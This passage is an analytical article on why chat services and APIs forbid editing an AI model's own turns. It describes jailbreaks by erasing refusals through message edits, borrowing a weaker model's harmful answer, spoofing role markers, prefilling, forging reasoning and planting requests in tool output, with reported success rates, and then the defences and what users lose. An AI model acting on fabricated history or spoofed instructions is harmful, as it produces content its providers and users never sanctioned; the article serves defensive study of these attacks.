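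An attacker must be able to edit the assistant's turn to remove a warning from an answer, but can often remove a refusal without that ability. Many chat products let users edit their own earlier messages. The product then removes the old reply and everything after it from the context, and the model answers the edited message with no refusal in its context. Starting a new chat also clears the refusal but loses the earlier conversation. By editing instead, an attacker who has spent ten turns building up to a request can retry the eleventh and keep the first ten.

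A calculation with invented numbers shows why this could matter. Suppose an attempt has a 5% chance of success when the context contains no refusals. If the attacker erases every refusal and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries is 64%. If the refusals stay in the context and each one halves the chance of the next attempt, the chance of at least one success is only about 10%. None of the studies above measured this effect with a real chat product's edit button, and it probably varies between models as much as it did in Jordan's tests.

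Protecting the assistant's turns doesn't stop a user from editing their own message and retrying after a refusal. To prevent this, a provider would have to remove the edit button or keep the refused attempts in the model's context after the edit. Either change would also affect people correcting a typo. Limiting how often a user can retry would slow an attacker down.

### Borrowing an answer from another model

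Harmful text in the assistant's turns can also be text the model wrote itself. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), every model that initially refused became substantially more likely to comply as an adversarial user persisted. The user's messages generally became safer while the assistant's replies became less safe, so the wording of the latest message cannot explain the decline. The researchers suggest that earlier concessions, which remain in the context, encourage further ones, but they don't claim that this is the only cause.

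A user who can switch models during a chat may be able to get that first concession from a weaker model. Suppose a service offers an old model that is easy to jailbreak and a new one that is much more capable. The user persuades the old model to give a crude harmful answer, then switches to the new model and asks it to improve the answer. The new model receives a context in which "the assistant" has already complied. This argument circulated online in December 2025. If it is right, a chat service is only as secure as the weakest model it offers.

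Keeping the history on the provider's servers does not stop a user from getting a harmful answer from one model and then switching to another, because the history is authentic. A cryptographic signature would only confirm that the provider's model wrote the answer. To prevent the attack, the provider would have to block switching in the middle of a conversation, remove the earlier model's replies when the user switches, or screen them for harmful content first. One user who checked at the time found that Claude's chat product blocked such switches, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok allowed them.

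The person who proposed the attack gave a hypothetical conversation but no measurements. One skeptic asked for working examples and got one report, about an image model. The skeptic also expected reasoning to weaken the attack, because a model that thinks before answering can examine the request afresh, and suggested that developers could train models on more conversations that change direction. The proposer accepted that more capable models sometimes avoid the attack. The results for gpt-oss-120b give some support to the skeptic's expectation about reasoning, since that model usually reasoned its way back to a refusal even after Struppek and colleagues had written the start of its reasoning.

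The old model has already supplied the crude answer, so switching adds only the harm of whatever the new model contributes. The user could also paste the crude answer into a message and ask for improvements, which no restriction on switching prevents. The pasted text would then appear as the user's rather than the assistant's, so the danger of switching depends on how much that difference affects the new model's response.

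### Imitating a turn inside a message

A user who can write only in the user's turn can still type text that looks like a conversation. Role markers are reserved tokens, but each also has a written form that anyone can type. If the provider's software converted that text into the reserved token, a user could close the user's turn and open an assistant turn within a single message. Every restriction on editing would then fail, including those that rely on conversation history stored on the server.

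Providers must therefore encode typed markers as ordinary text or reject messages that contain them. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI's service returned an error when it detected reserved tokens in the input.

Neutralizing the markers prevents exact forgery, but a model may still accept an imitation. Wei and colleagues placed an invented conversation inside a user message and asked the model to repeat its most recent reply. A model that repeated the invented reply instead of its real one had taken the invented conversation as part of the history. They could find formats that worked without knowing the model's own markers. Their success rates in using false histories to obtain forbidden content reached 98% on GPT-3.5, 97% on Llama 2 and 86% on Llama 3. Llama 2's resistance to Microsoft's false offer therefore did not extend to false histories in general.

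In *Dialogue Injection Attack*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) obtained harmful answers from GPT-4o for 82% of requests and from Llama-3.1-8B for 89% when they allowed ten tries. One of their two methods also disguised the harmful words, so the false history does not explain all of that success.

Newer models can still be fooled by imitated messages. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, studied a related case in which text from a tool, such as a web page or an email that the model reads, imitates a message from the user. They built a set of everyday tasks involving things like calendars and bank accounts, and planted an imitated request in the information that the model retrieved. Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out the planted request 72.5% of the time, and every other model they tested did so more than 95% of the time.

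In a second set of tasks, some openly malicious, Claude Opus 5 complied about as often with requests from an imitated user (29.7%) as with requests from the real one (28.6%). These tests allowed any characters in the tool's output, whereas a real tool might filter some out. They measured whether a model mistakes who is speaking, and did not test whether an imitated assistant turn makes it answer a harmful request.

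The mistake is surprising because a model could reliably identify the role of any text by finding the most recent reserved token and reading the role that follows it. Edelman and colleagues note that even a very small network could apply this rule. But cruder rules work almost as well during training. A model can judge by content, since short instructions usually come from users and blocks of data usually come from tools. It can also look for anything shaped like a role marker, without checking for a reserved token.

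When the researchers tested these cues separately, models relied on them to different degrees. Misleading content almost never worked on Gemini 3.6 Flash, but false markers around random text did. GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to misleading content. The balance between style and markers evidently depends on the model, which complicates Ye and colleagues' conclusion from gpt-oss-20b that style outweighs markers.

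Training a model against one kind of imitation gave little protection against the other. Edelman and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3.5-27B to ignore misleading content and another to ignore false markers. Each copy did very well on new examples of the kind it had trained on. The first copy improved only slightly against a few styles of false marker and not at all against imitations of Qwen's own markers. The second did not improve against misleading content. Tests on a small model built for the purpose point to a possible reason. After training against misleading content, that model shifted its attention to the apparent role labels but did not learn to tell real markers from false ones.

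Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejects plain "USER:" labels, perhaps likewise because it was trained against that one familiar format. Edelman and colleagues tried several styles of false marker on each model and kept the most effective, as a determined attacker would. Blocking edits to the real turns still makes the attack harder, because the attacker must then find a false marker that works on that particular model.

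## How do chat products and APIs restrict editing?

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all let people edit their own messages and get a new reply. Depending on the product, people can also branch the conversation or switch models partway through. None of the three offers an ordinary way to edit the model's messages. The company's server, not the model, enforces this restriction by keeping its own copy of the conversation and controlling what the user's app can add to it.

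The server adds whatever arrives from the app to its copy of the conversation as a user turn. It saves only the model's own output as an assistant turn, so nobody can insert an offer of help that the model never made. A user with some technical skill can edit a reply in their own browser, but this changes only what they see, because the model reads the server's copy.

Editing a prompt or regenerating a reply fits within this arrangement because the model still writes every reply, even though the user chooses which ones stay in the context.

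### What APIs still accept

Developers who store the conversation themselves can edit it more freely, because the server has no copy to compare with the history they send. The server can still check whether a request ends with an assistant message and, if it does, return an error without running the model, which rules out prefills. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* describes this rule for Claude models from version 4.6 onward. The rule also applies when developers buy access to Claude from other companies. *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, by cormierjohn, reports an error on the data platform Databricks that read in part "The conversation must end with a user message." *Bug*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes the same rejection on Google's cloud.

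The check does not depend on what the prefill contains, so an opening brace meant to produce JSON gets the same error as a phrase agreeing to help with a weapon.

Anthropic suggests that developers who used prefills to resume an interrupted answer instead quote the end of that answer in a user message and ask the model to continue. The quoted words are then in the model's context, but labeled as the user's, and the model generates the first token of its new turn itself. This difference can greatly affect whether an attack works. Li and colleagues' attack almost never worked on DeepSeek V3 when the model generated its own first words.

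Anthropic still accepts complete assistant turns anywhere before the final message and does not verify that Claude wrote them. OpenAI has also treated partial and complete replies differently. In *All of Ted Sanders's Comments + Replies*, a collection of forum posts, OpenAI employee Ted Sanders wrote that the company disables prefilling in its API, by which he mainly meant supplying a partial reply that the model tries to continue. OpenAI did allow developers to fabricate a complete reply.

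Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes partial prefills as more powerful than complete fabricated turns. Anthropic still tests the model against complete fabricated turns because outsiders can still send them. An automated auditor writes harmful turns in the model's voice, and a second model scores how badly the tested model behaves afterward. Opus 4.6 was slightly less vulnerable than its predecessor, Opus 4.5.

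Whether a developer can still use prefills depends on the model and on the company providing access. Anthropic accepts them on models older than version 4.6, but it is retiring those models. It withdrew Opus 4.1 in August 2026 and plans to withdraw Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. Haiku 4.5 is the only model covered by its current prompting guide that accepts a prefill.

DeepSeek V3 accepted prefills in 2025 tests by Li and colleagues, as did Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2026 tests by Do. Both are older models, and a company can change its rules from one model to the next. The service Do used to access Llama-3.1-8B rejected prefills.

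### Sealing the model's reasoning

A model often needs its earlier reasoning in later requests, for example while it works through the results of several tools. A client that stores this reasoning with the rest of the history could read or change it. Anthropic therefore encrypts the reasoning in a thinking block. The client stores the block and sends it back with the next request, and the server decrypts it for the model.

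Each thinking block carries a signature, a string of characters that lets the server detect changes. In a typical system of this kind, the server calculates the signature with a secret key. A client can copy a signature but can't produce a valid one for reasoning it made up. An attacker therefore can't forge a thinking block in which Claude appears to conclude that a harmful request is allowed. Struppek and colleagues forged this kind of reasoning for open-weight models, whose reasoning is readable.

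Sealing protects only the reasoning itself, so a client could still place a genuine block in a conversation with different instructions. Anthropic's newest models prevent this with a rule the company calls preserved thinking. According to Anthropic, when a client sends a block back, the API checks that the system prompt, the list of tools and every earlier message are the same as when the model produced the block.

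This example uses a conversation from Anthropic's documentation, with a simplified calculation and invented signatures. A user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The model reasons about the request and asks which file the test is in. The API returns this reply with a thinking block whose signature, A71, depends on both the reasoning and the text before it. The user then names the file, and the developer's program sends the whole conversation back.

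| First user message in the new request | Signature on the block | Signature that the server calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the failing test. | A71 | A71 | The signatures match, and the model can use its earlier reasoning |
| Delete the failing test. | A71 | 3C9 | The signatures differ, and the API returns an error |

Changing even one word triggers the error, and the server can detect the change without storing a copy of the original message. The real error shows which block failed first and usually what changed, such as the system prompt or the list of tools.

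A developer can instead tell the API to drop any thinking block that fails. The API then removes that block and every thinking block after it, and the model answers from the visible conversation without its earlier reasoning. It removes the later blocks because each one records the block before it. A client can remove the earliest blocks, but removing one from the middle invalidates every block after it.

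| Change between two requests | Do later thinking blocks stay valid? |
|---|---|
| Add a message at the end | Yes |
| Change the maximum length of the reply | Yes |
| Have Anthropic's server summarize the older turns | Yes |
| Correct a typo in an earlier user message | No |
| Update the time of day in the main system prompt | No |
| Add an ordinary tool to the list partway through | No |
| Link to an image that has changed since the last request | No |

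Anthropic's server can summarize or delete old material without breaking the chain, because the API checks the conversation the client sent, not the server's shortened version. Clients may only add to the record, so a developer who wants to change the model's instructions partway through adds a new system message instead of rewriting the old one. Anthropic also offers reminders that stay in the record but that the model sees for only one turn.

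Developers can still rewrite a conversation under the rule on preserved thinking. They can remove all the thinking blocks, edit the remaining text and send it. Anthropic recommends removing the blocks as one way to recover from the error. An attacker who invents a whole conversation has no genuine thinking blocks to remove, so the check has nothing to reject. The attacker can therefore still make it look as if the model has already offered forbidden help, although the model may still refuse.

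Even with the blocks left in place, a developer could apparently rewrite the model's latest visible answer before sending the next message. The check covers only what comes before a block, and the answer comes after it, so the block would still pass. The next block would then be tied to the rewritten answer.

Anthropic also limits which models can read a block. Claude Opus 5.5 can read reasoning from Opus 5 but not from the company's Fable or Mythos models, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. If a conversation moves to a model that can't read a block, the API drops the block and the request still succeeds. On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it.

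Developers can also no longer turn off reasoning on some models. On Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, a request to disable thinking returns an error, though developers can still lower the effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons. Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 found that turning off extended thinking (lengthy reasoning before an answer) or choosing the lowest effort setting made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. However, Anthropic's guide to Opus 5.5 does not present the restriction on disabling thinking as a safety measure.

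### When the rules changed

OpenAI already refused prefills while Anthropic was recommending them to developers. Anthropic introduced its own restrictions later, and its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) give the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reason Anthropic gives |
|---|---|---|
| February 5 | Claude Opus 4.6 launches without support for prefills | Newer models rarely need them |
| September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 launches with preserved thinking, enforced for accounts created since August 31 | Protection against distillation |
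| September 22 to October 7 | Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 launch with the same rule for new accounts | Protection against distillation |
| November 2 | Message threads, an optional form of server-held history, enter beta | Smaller requests and a faster start to each reply |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launch with preserved thinking for every account | Protection against distillation |

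Users with older accounts can still edit the history on Fable 5.1 and the three 5.5 models without triggering the error, unless they turn the check on. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says the company started with new accounts because distillation-related abuse is most concentrated there.

Message threads resemble a chat product's arrangement, but they do not restrict anyone, because a developer can ignore them and keep sending the full history. They also cannot replace the client's copy, because Anthropic deletes them within an hour of their last use. If a customer leaves a support chat for lunch, the shop's software will need its own record to continue the conversation.

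### Why the companies restricted editing

Sanders said OpenAI refused prefills for safety reasons. He described them as a known jailbreak method that, as far as he knew, no model resisted perfectly, though he acknowledged that customers loved the extra control. He wanted Anthropic to disable prefills too. He argued that the longer some providers kept allowing them, the more likely all providers were to give up and offer less safe configurations. He presented this as his own opinion and was open to the possibility that prefills add little to the harm other jailbreaks can do.

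Someone who apparently worked at Anthropic replied to Sanders that one reason the company still allowed prefills was that it believed its Constitutional Classifiers were robust to them. These are separate models that screen requests and replies for harmful content. If they are robust, Anthropic could let developers write part of the model's turn and rely on the classifiers to catch dangerous output.

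Anthropic later removed prefills. It tells developers that its models are now intelligent enough, and follow instructions well enough, that most uses of prefills no longer require them. It lists getting around unnecessary refusals as one of those uses and says that Claude now judges better when to refuse. A forum comment attributes the removal to jailbreaks, but Anthropic does not give that reason in its advice to developers or in the Opus 4.6 system card's discussion of prefills.

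Jailbreaks may still have influenced Anthropic's decision to remove prefilling. When the company scores its audits of Opus 4.6, it tells the scoring model to disregard much of the bad behavior that follows a partial prefill, because the public can no longer misuse the model this way. Anthropic thus counts the removal as protection, even if it doesn't state that as the purpose.

Anthropic may also have had an engineering reason to drop prefills. It never supported them together with extended thinking, and its newer models increasingly rely on reasoning before they answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.6 rejected prefills even when developers turned extended thinking off.

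Anthropic's stated reason for the restriction on preserved thinking is to prevent distillation, which here means training another model on Claude's outputs without permission. Distillers want Claude's reasoning as well as its answers, because the reasoning shows another model how to reach them. Encryption keeps distillers from reading a thinking block, but Claude must be able to read it. According to Anthropic, distillers could edit the conversation before the block to make Claude print the hidden reasoning. Some campaigns use thousands of fake accounts to do this.

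Once the API ties a block to the original conversation, a distiller can no longer change the instructions before it. They can still add a message at the end that asks for the reasoning, because the API accepts additions. As a separate defense, Anthropic may decline requests that push Claude to reproduce its reasoning.

The rule's details fit this explanation. The API drops Fable 5.2's reasoning when a conversation moves to a less capable Claude model, but keeps the weaker model's reasoning when a conversation moves up to Fable 5.2. This protects the most valuable reasoning from models with weaker safeguards. A rule aimed mainly at jailbreaks would probably focus more on the upward move, because an attacker can use it to give a strong model harmful text from a weaker one.

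The purposes overlap. Anthropic's technical documentation describes the check as preventing someone from replaying reasoning under different, "potentially adversarial" instructions, which could include some jailbreaks. Anthropic also warns that models trained on Claude's reasoning can acquire its abilities without its safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development. Preventing this kind of training, called distillation, also protects Anthropic commercially, since rivals could otherwise copy abilities it paid to develop.

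Anthropic's second reason for letting only the original account read a thinking block is that the reasoning may contain private information. This information isn't visible in the transcript, so a person could share it without knowing. The limit also makes it harder for distillers to move material to new accounts after Anthropic bans their old ones.

### Models that people run themselves

All these restrictions depend on software that a company runs between the user and the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs that software themselves, so they can delete a check that rejects prefills or send tokens straight to the model. They can also replace the developer's chat template if it requires the conversation to end with a user message.

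Signatures don't solve this problem for open-weight models. They work for Anthropic because it alone controls the server that checks them, and a client that fails the check gets no answer from the model. The developer of an open-weight model could distribute software that checks signatures and keep the signing key secret, but users could remove the check. Training the model to demand a signature would not help much either, since users can alter its parameters.

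A company that hosts an open-weight model can impose any of these rules on its own customers. In Do's test, for example, the host of Llama-3.1-8B restricted prefills. The rules apply only to people using that host, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the same model without them.

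## What do people who use chat products lose?

Suppose someone uses a chat product to plan ten days in Portugal with two children. At turn 3 the user asks which towns to stay in. At turn 4 the model suggests four and remarks that each is an easy drive from the last. The user doesn't drive but misses the remark because they are looking for town names. Later replies recommend a farmhouse far from any station and a day trip to a remote beach. The user doesn't notice the mistake until turn 16, when the model's budget includes a rental car.

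Chat products don't let the user edit the sentence in turn 4, which would be the obvious fix. The user can instead object in a new message, edit turn 3, or paste a summary into a new chat.

| Repair | Work for the user | What the user loses | Where the car remains in the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct turn 4 in place (not available) | Rewrite one sentence | Nothing | In any later reply that mentions it |
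| Object in a new message | Type one sentence | Nothing | In turn 4 and any later reply that mentions it |
| Edit turn 3 | Add "we won't have a car", then ask six later questions again | Seven replies, some of them useful | Nowhere |
| Start again with a summary | Write or check the summary | Whatever the summary leaves out | Only in the summary, if it repeats the mistake |

If it takes two minutes to ask each question again and read the answer, editing turn 3 adds about 12 minutes. The model may also choose different towns the second time, which would disrupt any bookings the user has already made. If the user had noticed the mistake at turn 4, the same edit would have added almost no time.

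Correcting turn 4 in place would not fully fix the conversation either. The later replies would still include the farmhouse, the beach and the rental car, so the user would have to correct those replies too or have the model rewrite them.

### Objecting in a new message

The easiest way for a user to correct a model's mistake is to object, but that leaves the mistake in the context. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied how models handle their own early guesses. They took 600 tasks, such as writing code or solving school mathematics problems, and split each instruction into pieces. Another model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long it takes him to have 60. A model that answers before the user mentions the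 melting will give three hours, but the right answer is five.

Fifteen models performed 39% worse on average when they received the information in pieces rather than in one message. The models often proposed a full answer too early, filled the gaps with guesses and then relied on those guesses. They also became much less consistent. Over ten runs of the same task, a model's 90th-percentile score fell by 16% on average, while the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles grew by 112%.

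The researchers then tested whether repeating the information helped, using two models and four of the six kinds of task.

| How the model received the information | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| All the pieces as a list in one message | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| In pieces over several messages | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| In pieces, then all of it again in a final message | 66.5% | 76.6% |
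| In pieces, with everything so far repeated each time | 61.8% | 65.3% |

Restating everything at the end of the conversation recovered about half of what GPT-4o had lost, while giving the model the same list in a fresh conversation recovered nearly all of the loss. The difference, about 14 percentage points for GPT-4o and 18 for GPT-4o-mini, roughly measures the error that remains when the old conversation stays in the context. It may exaggerate the problem in the Portugal case, because a user who says "we don't have a car" points directly at the mistake, which the simulated user didn't do.

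Newer models have trouble with discarded ideas too. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 414 tasks in which the user sometimes proposed a change. In one, the user is buying four bags, suggests two instead, and then decides to stay with four. Average accuracy was 55.4% when the user never raised the change and 47.4% when the user raised and rejected it. More than half of that drop may come from the extra conversation, since two harmless clarifications lowered accuracy to 51.0%.

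Over all the tasks, a change that the user rejected lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy from 63% to 54%, but Claude Sonnet 5's only from 61% to 58%. When the user accepted the change, Sonnet 5 was as accurate as when nobody mentioned it. The user suggested the change in every case. Accuracy might fall more when the user rejects a change that the model suggested.

One plain correction probably reduces a recent model's accuracy only slightly. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), GPT 5.5's accuracy fell only from 99% to 97% when a simulated user revised details of a mathematics problem twice. It fell to 80.5% when the conversation had six changes of different kinds, including switches to a new task. The Portugal user may get a good answer after objecting once, but a worse one if the dates, the budget and the number of travelers also change.

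Scores also fall in tests with more natural follow-up questions. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5's score on real patients' questions dropped from 75.2 to 59.0 after the first question. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 lost 6.1 points between the opening request and the second follow-up. Neither result isolates the effect of earlier mistakes. Follow-up questions may be harder, and *ToolTurns* warns that its judge could not see some of the evidence behind later answers.

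### Starting again

Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to try again in a new one. They suggest first asking the model, "Please consolidate everything I've told you so far," and pasting the result into the new chat, though they call this advice cumbersome. The wording is useful because it covers only what the user said. The Portugal user never mentioned a car, so the model should leave it out. A summary of "our plan so far" would probably include it.

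A summary of the assistant's earlier replies usually preserves enough context for a good next answer. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took real conversations, kept the user's messages and replaced each of the assistant's earlier replies with one sentence (*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*). A second model often rated the next answer as good as one based on the full conversation, and sometimes better. About 36% of the users' later messages needed no earlier context, but deleting the whole history made the answers substantially worse.

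These averages are less reassuring for a user who needs one particular detail. If the user liked a guesthouse from turn 10 and the summary contains only "discussed places to stay", the model can't recover the guesthouse's name. The user has to find it in the old chat and also check the summary for any mistakes it has carried over.

Branching saves some of this work because it keeps the old version of a conversation beside the new one. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) describes ContextBranch, an open-source tool that applies the idea to programming, where people often want to try several approaches from the same starting point. A branch made at turn 3 would keep the Portugal user's old plan, but the user would still have to copy the useful parts of turns 6 to 16 into the new branch.

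### What editing the reply would add

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, came closest to testing the missing edit button. They gave Laban and colleagues' tasks to five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. All five scored lower when the information came in pieces, with drops from 13.7 points for Luna to 22.4 for Qwen3-14B.

The researchers then chose 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version. In each one, they replaced one earlier assistant reply with "Acknowledged", sent the user's later messages again and let the model write new replies. They repeated this for each earlier reply. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the final result. In 48.4% of the 157 conversations with a right or wrong answer, at least one replacement turned failure into success.

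In the Portugal case, this would mean changing turn 4 and having the product automatically redo every reply after it. A simple edit button would leave the later replies as they were.

The 48.4% figure probably overstates the benefit of editing. The researchers selected conversations that had gone badly, tried about six replacements on each and counted a success if any of them worked. Models' responses also vary from run to run, so some of these conversations would have gone better on a second attempt with no edit. When the researchers ran 60 of the most influential replacements three times each, only 72% had the same kind of effect every time.

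In another respect, the test put editing at a disadvantage. It replaced replies with "Acknowledged", which removes a mistake without supplying the correct fact, while a person would write that the family is traveling by train. A person may also know which reply to change, whereas the researchers tried every one. On average, replacing a reply helped at 32% of the positions, made no difference at 58% and did harm at 11%. How recent a reply was barely predicted whether replacing it would help.

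A much less selective repair, removing everything the model had said, fixed 303 of 595 failed conversations but made 195 of 1,329 successful ones fail, a net gain of about 6 percentage points in the success rate. It helped most in tasks that involved calling software tools and made results worse in programming, probably because the model needed its earlier drafts.

Mistakes like the one in turn 4 seem to be common. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 continue 150 recorded ChatGPT conversations and used another model to look for material wrongly carried over from earlier replies. The second model found some in 14.3% of the new replies and in 39.3% of the conversations. In one example, a user asked for code to analyze data with one method and later asked for a different method. The new code kept a setting from the old method, which caused a bug.

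When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with irrelevant text of the same length, all 96 errors of the three most common kinds disappeared. This suggests that the content of the earlier replies caused the errors, not just the length of the conversation. The result is less impressive than it sounds because of how the test was designed, since an error can hardly count as carried over once its source is gone.

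These experiments used simulated users, scripts or recorded messages instead of giving people an edit button, so they don't measure how often people would notice a mistake, find its source and correct it properly. A person who can see the model's text may also introduce new errors while fixing old ones.

### Fiction and role-play

Writers may want to edit the model's text even when it contains no mistake. Suppose a novelist asks for the next scene and likes all of it except the last line, in which a character gives away a secret too early. The novelist wants to rewrite that line and have the model continue from there, because asking for a new reply would lose the sentences worth keeping.

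In a chat product, the novelist can paste the revised scene into a message and ask the model to continue. The context then contains two versions of the scene, and the secret is out in only one of them. The model may draw on the wrong version. Huang and colleagues describe a similar case in which a user introduced a new location into a story and the model confused it with an earlier one.

Starting a new chat works better for a story than for a holiday plan, since the revised manuscript already contains most of what the model needs. Pasting it in and asking for the next scene takes little effort once, but a writer who revises every scene has to do it every time and repeat any notes about style and plot. A product could avoid this by keeping the manuscript in a separate document that the user can edit and the model rereads for each scene. The record of the model's messages could then stay fixed.

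That solution suits role-play less well, because the conversation is the story. If a character who should be curt gives a long, sentimental speech, the speech becomes an example for later replies. A new message asking for a shorter answer interrupts the scene and leaves the speech in place. Regenerating the reply helps if the user acts at once and doesn't mind losing the whole speech. The user wants to cut the speech to one line, as if the character had never said the rest.

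When a user shortens a character's line in a role-play, the context contains a reply the model didn't write. The same kind of edit could make the character agree to explain something dangerous, so a product can't offer unrestricted editing for role-play without loosening the restriction. People who want this freedom need an API that accepts edited replies, or an open-weight model.

It is hard to estimate how much the quality of fiction suffers. Laban and colleagues left creative writing out of their experiments because researchers have not settled how to score it. Unlike a mathematics answer, a scene has no single correct version, and a reader might prefer the one in which the secret comes out early.

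### Is safety the reason the button is missing?

Alex Komoroske, who writes weekly notes on technology, wanted to edit earlier messages in a chat to remove dead ends and odd assumptions before they spoiled the rest of the conversation. In the August 11, 2025 issue of his notes, Bits and Bobs, he argued that the feature would be technically easy to provide and that chat products lack it because it is "too niche a feature, too pro, too confusing." He wrote that ChatGPT has so many users that it has to focus on those with little interest in advanced controls.

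Anthropic's API gives this explanation some support. It still accepts fabricated turns, so the company evidently considers them safe enough to offer to some outsiders. Storing conversations on a server also has ordinary advantages, such as letting people open the same chat on a phone and a laptop, so the protection that Microsoft credits to it may have begun as a side effect.

Simplicity doesn't explain as well why chat products lack an optional setting for editing replies, since most people would never see it. Some chat products already offer branches, which are at least as confusing as a corrected reply. People who can't program can also use a chat product, so an edit button there would let many more would-be attackers fabricate turns than an API does. Simplicity is probably enough to explain why companies didn't build the feature, and safety is a good reason not to add it now.

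If Komoroske is right, dropping the safety restriction would change nothing for most users, because the companies still wouldn't add an edit button. People who hold long conversations or write fiction would bear most of the loss, and the safety restriction would cause only part of it.

Letting users edit the model's replies would not fix most of the trouble in long conversations. In Li and colleagues' tests, the five models lost an average of about 19 points when information came in pieces, and replacing all their earlier replies recovered fewer than 3. Someone who knew where the mistake was should recover more by editing carefully. But *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the drop to a gap between what users express and what models understand, and proposes a second model that turns vague messages into explicit instructions. If that is correct,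 many users would gain more from clearer requests than from editing the replies.

### What users gain from a fixed record

Users also benefit when nobody can edit the model's replies. Suppose a parent asks about a child's medicine and returns to the chat a week later to check the dose. If the product allowed edits, the parent would have to remember whether the model gave that figure or whether it came from an edit made while trying out another question. The same doubt would arise when two people share an account, or when a user complains to the company about bad advice.

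People can still fake a screenshot, but with a fixed record a user who reopens the chat sees what the model wrote.

Accidental edits would be harder to notice than most typing errors. If the Portugal user changed a hotel's price from 900 euros to 90 by mistake, every later budget could use the wrong figure, and the model would have no record of the original. The model might also apologize for the error as its own, as GPT-5.2 did in one of Huang and colleagues' tests for irrelevant text that the researchers had put in its turns.

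A product that allowed editing could reduce these problems by marking each changed reply and letting readers open the original. The parent could then check the dose, and the traveler could find the real price. The marks would have to stay visible when someone shared the conversation, or other readers would still mistake the user's words for the model's.

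## What do developers and researchers lose?

Chat products never let people edit the model's replies, but developers who built on Claude could write the start of a reply, called a prefill. Anthropic encouraged this in its 2025 guide to prefills, writing that "a few prefilled sentences can vastly improve Claude's performance." Anthropic's new models have rejected prefills since February 2026, so developers have had to find a substitute for each use.

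| What developers used a prefill for | Today's substitute | Is it as good? |
|---|---|---|
| Force a format such as JSON | Structured outputs, an API feature that forces a reply to fit a given format | Usually better |
| Skip the introduction | An instruction to answer directly, plus code that deletes any introduction that remains | Nearly |
| Hold a character or a voice | Instructions, sample answers and reminders | Probably for most uses, but with less certainty |
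| Continue a reply that was cut off | A user message that quotes the end of the reply, or a fresh attempt | No |
| Repeat a reminder in a long conversation | The same reminder in the user's turn | Probably |
| Get past an unnecessary refusal | A clearer request | No, and a full equivalent would also help attackers |

### One extraction request, before and after

In an example from Anthropic's guide, a user asks Claude to extract the name, size, price and color from a product description as JSON. Without a prefill, Claude introduces the JSON with a sentence and explains each field in a list afterward. Claude returns only the data when the prefill is an opening brace.

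The right-hand column below shows the current method applied to the same description, with a schema (a list of the required fields and their types) and a reply written for this example.

| | With a prefill | With structured outputs |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer adds to the request | An assistant message containing { | A schema that requires a name and size as text, a price as a number, and colors as a list |
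| What the API returns | "name": "SmartHome Mini", "size": "5 inches wide", "price": "$49.99", "colors": ["black", "white"] } | {"name": "SmartHome Mini", "size": "5 inches wide", "price": 49.99, "colors": ["black", "white"]} |
| What the program does next | Adds the missing brace, reads the data and removes the dollar sign from the price | Reads the data |
| What the method guarantees | The first character | The name of every field and the type of every value |

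The prefill did not guarantee the right field names. The request asked for the "color", but Claude named the field "colors", so a program that looked for "color" would have found nothing. A schema prevents this mistake.

Anthropic's *Structured outputs* explains that the API turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may come next, and limits the model's choice of tokens to those that obey it. In the usual form of this technique, if x is the context including the reply so far, a permitted token y gets the probability

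P(y | x) / Σ P(z | x)

where the sum runs over every permitted token z. All other tokens get a probability of zero. At the start of the reply, the grammar requires an opening brace, which has the same effect as the prefill. The software then applies the same check to every later token.

A schema fixes only the form of an answer, so the price could still be wrong. The API can't enforce a minimum price, though some of Anthropic's software libraries check for one afterward. If Claude refuses or reaches its length limit, the reply may not fit the schema. The first request with a new schema is slower. AWS, which also sells access to Claude, warns that preparing a schema can take up to a few minutes, but it then keeps the result for 24 hours. A shop that processes thousands of descriptions with one schema would hardly notice the delay.

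The O'Reilly article objects that most APIs offer this control only for JSON, although the same technique could produce XML or restrict a model to legal chess moves. It also notes that writing JSON may lower the quality of a model's answers, whereas Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* says structured outputs have no impact on performance. Prefilling a brace also makes the model write JSON, so any such loss isn't a reason to prefer prefilling.

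Structured outputs left beta testing on February 4, 2026, the day before Anthropic launched its first model without prefills, so most developers who wanted JSON had a replacement for prefills ready. But according to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, organizations that manage their own encryption keys can't use structured outputs on the Fable models.

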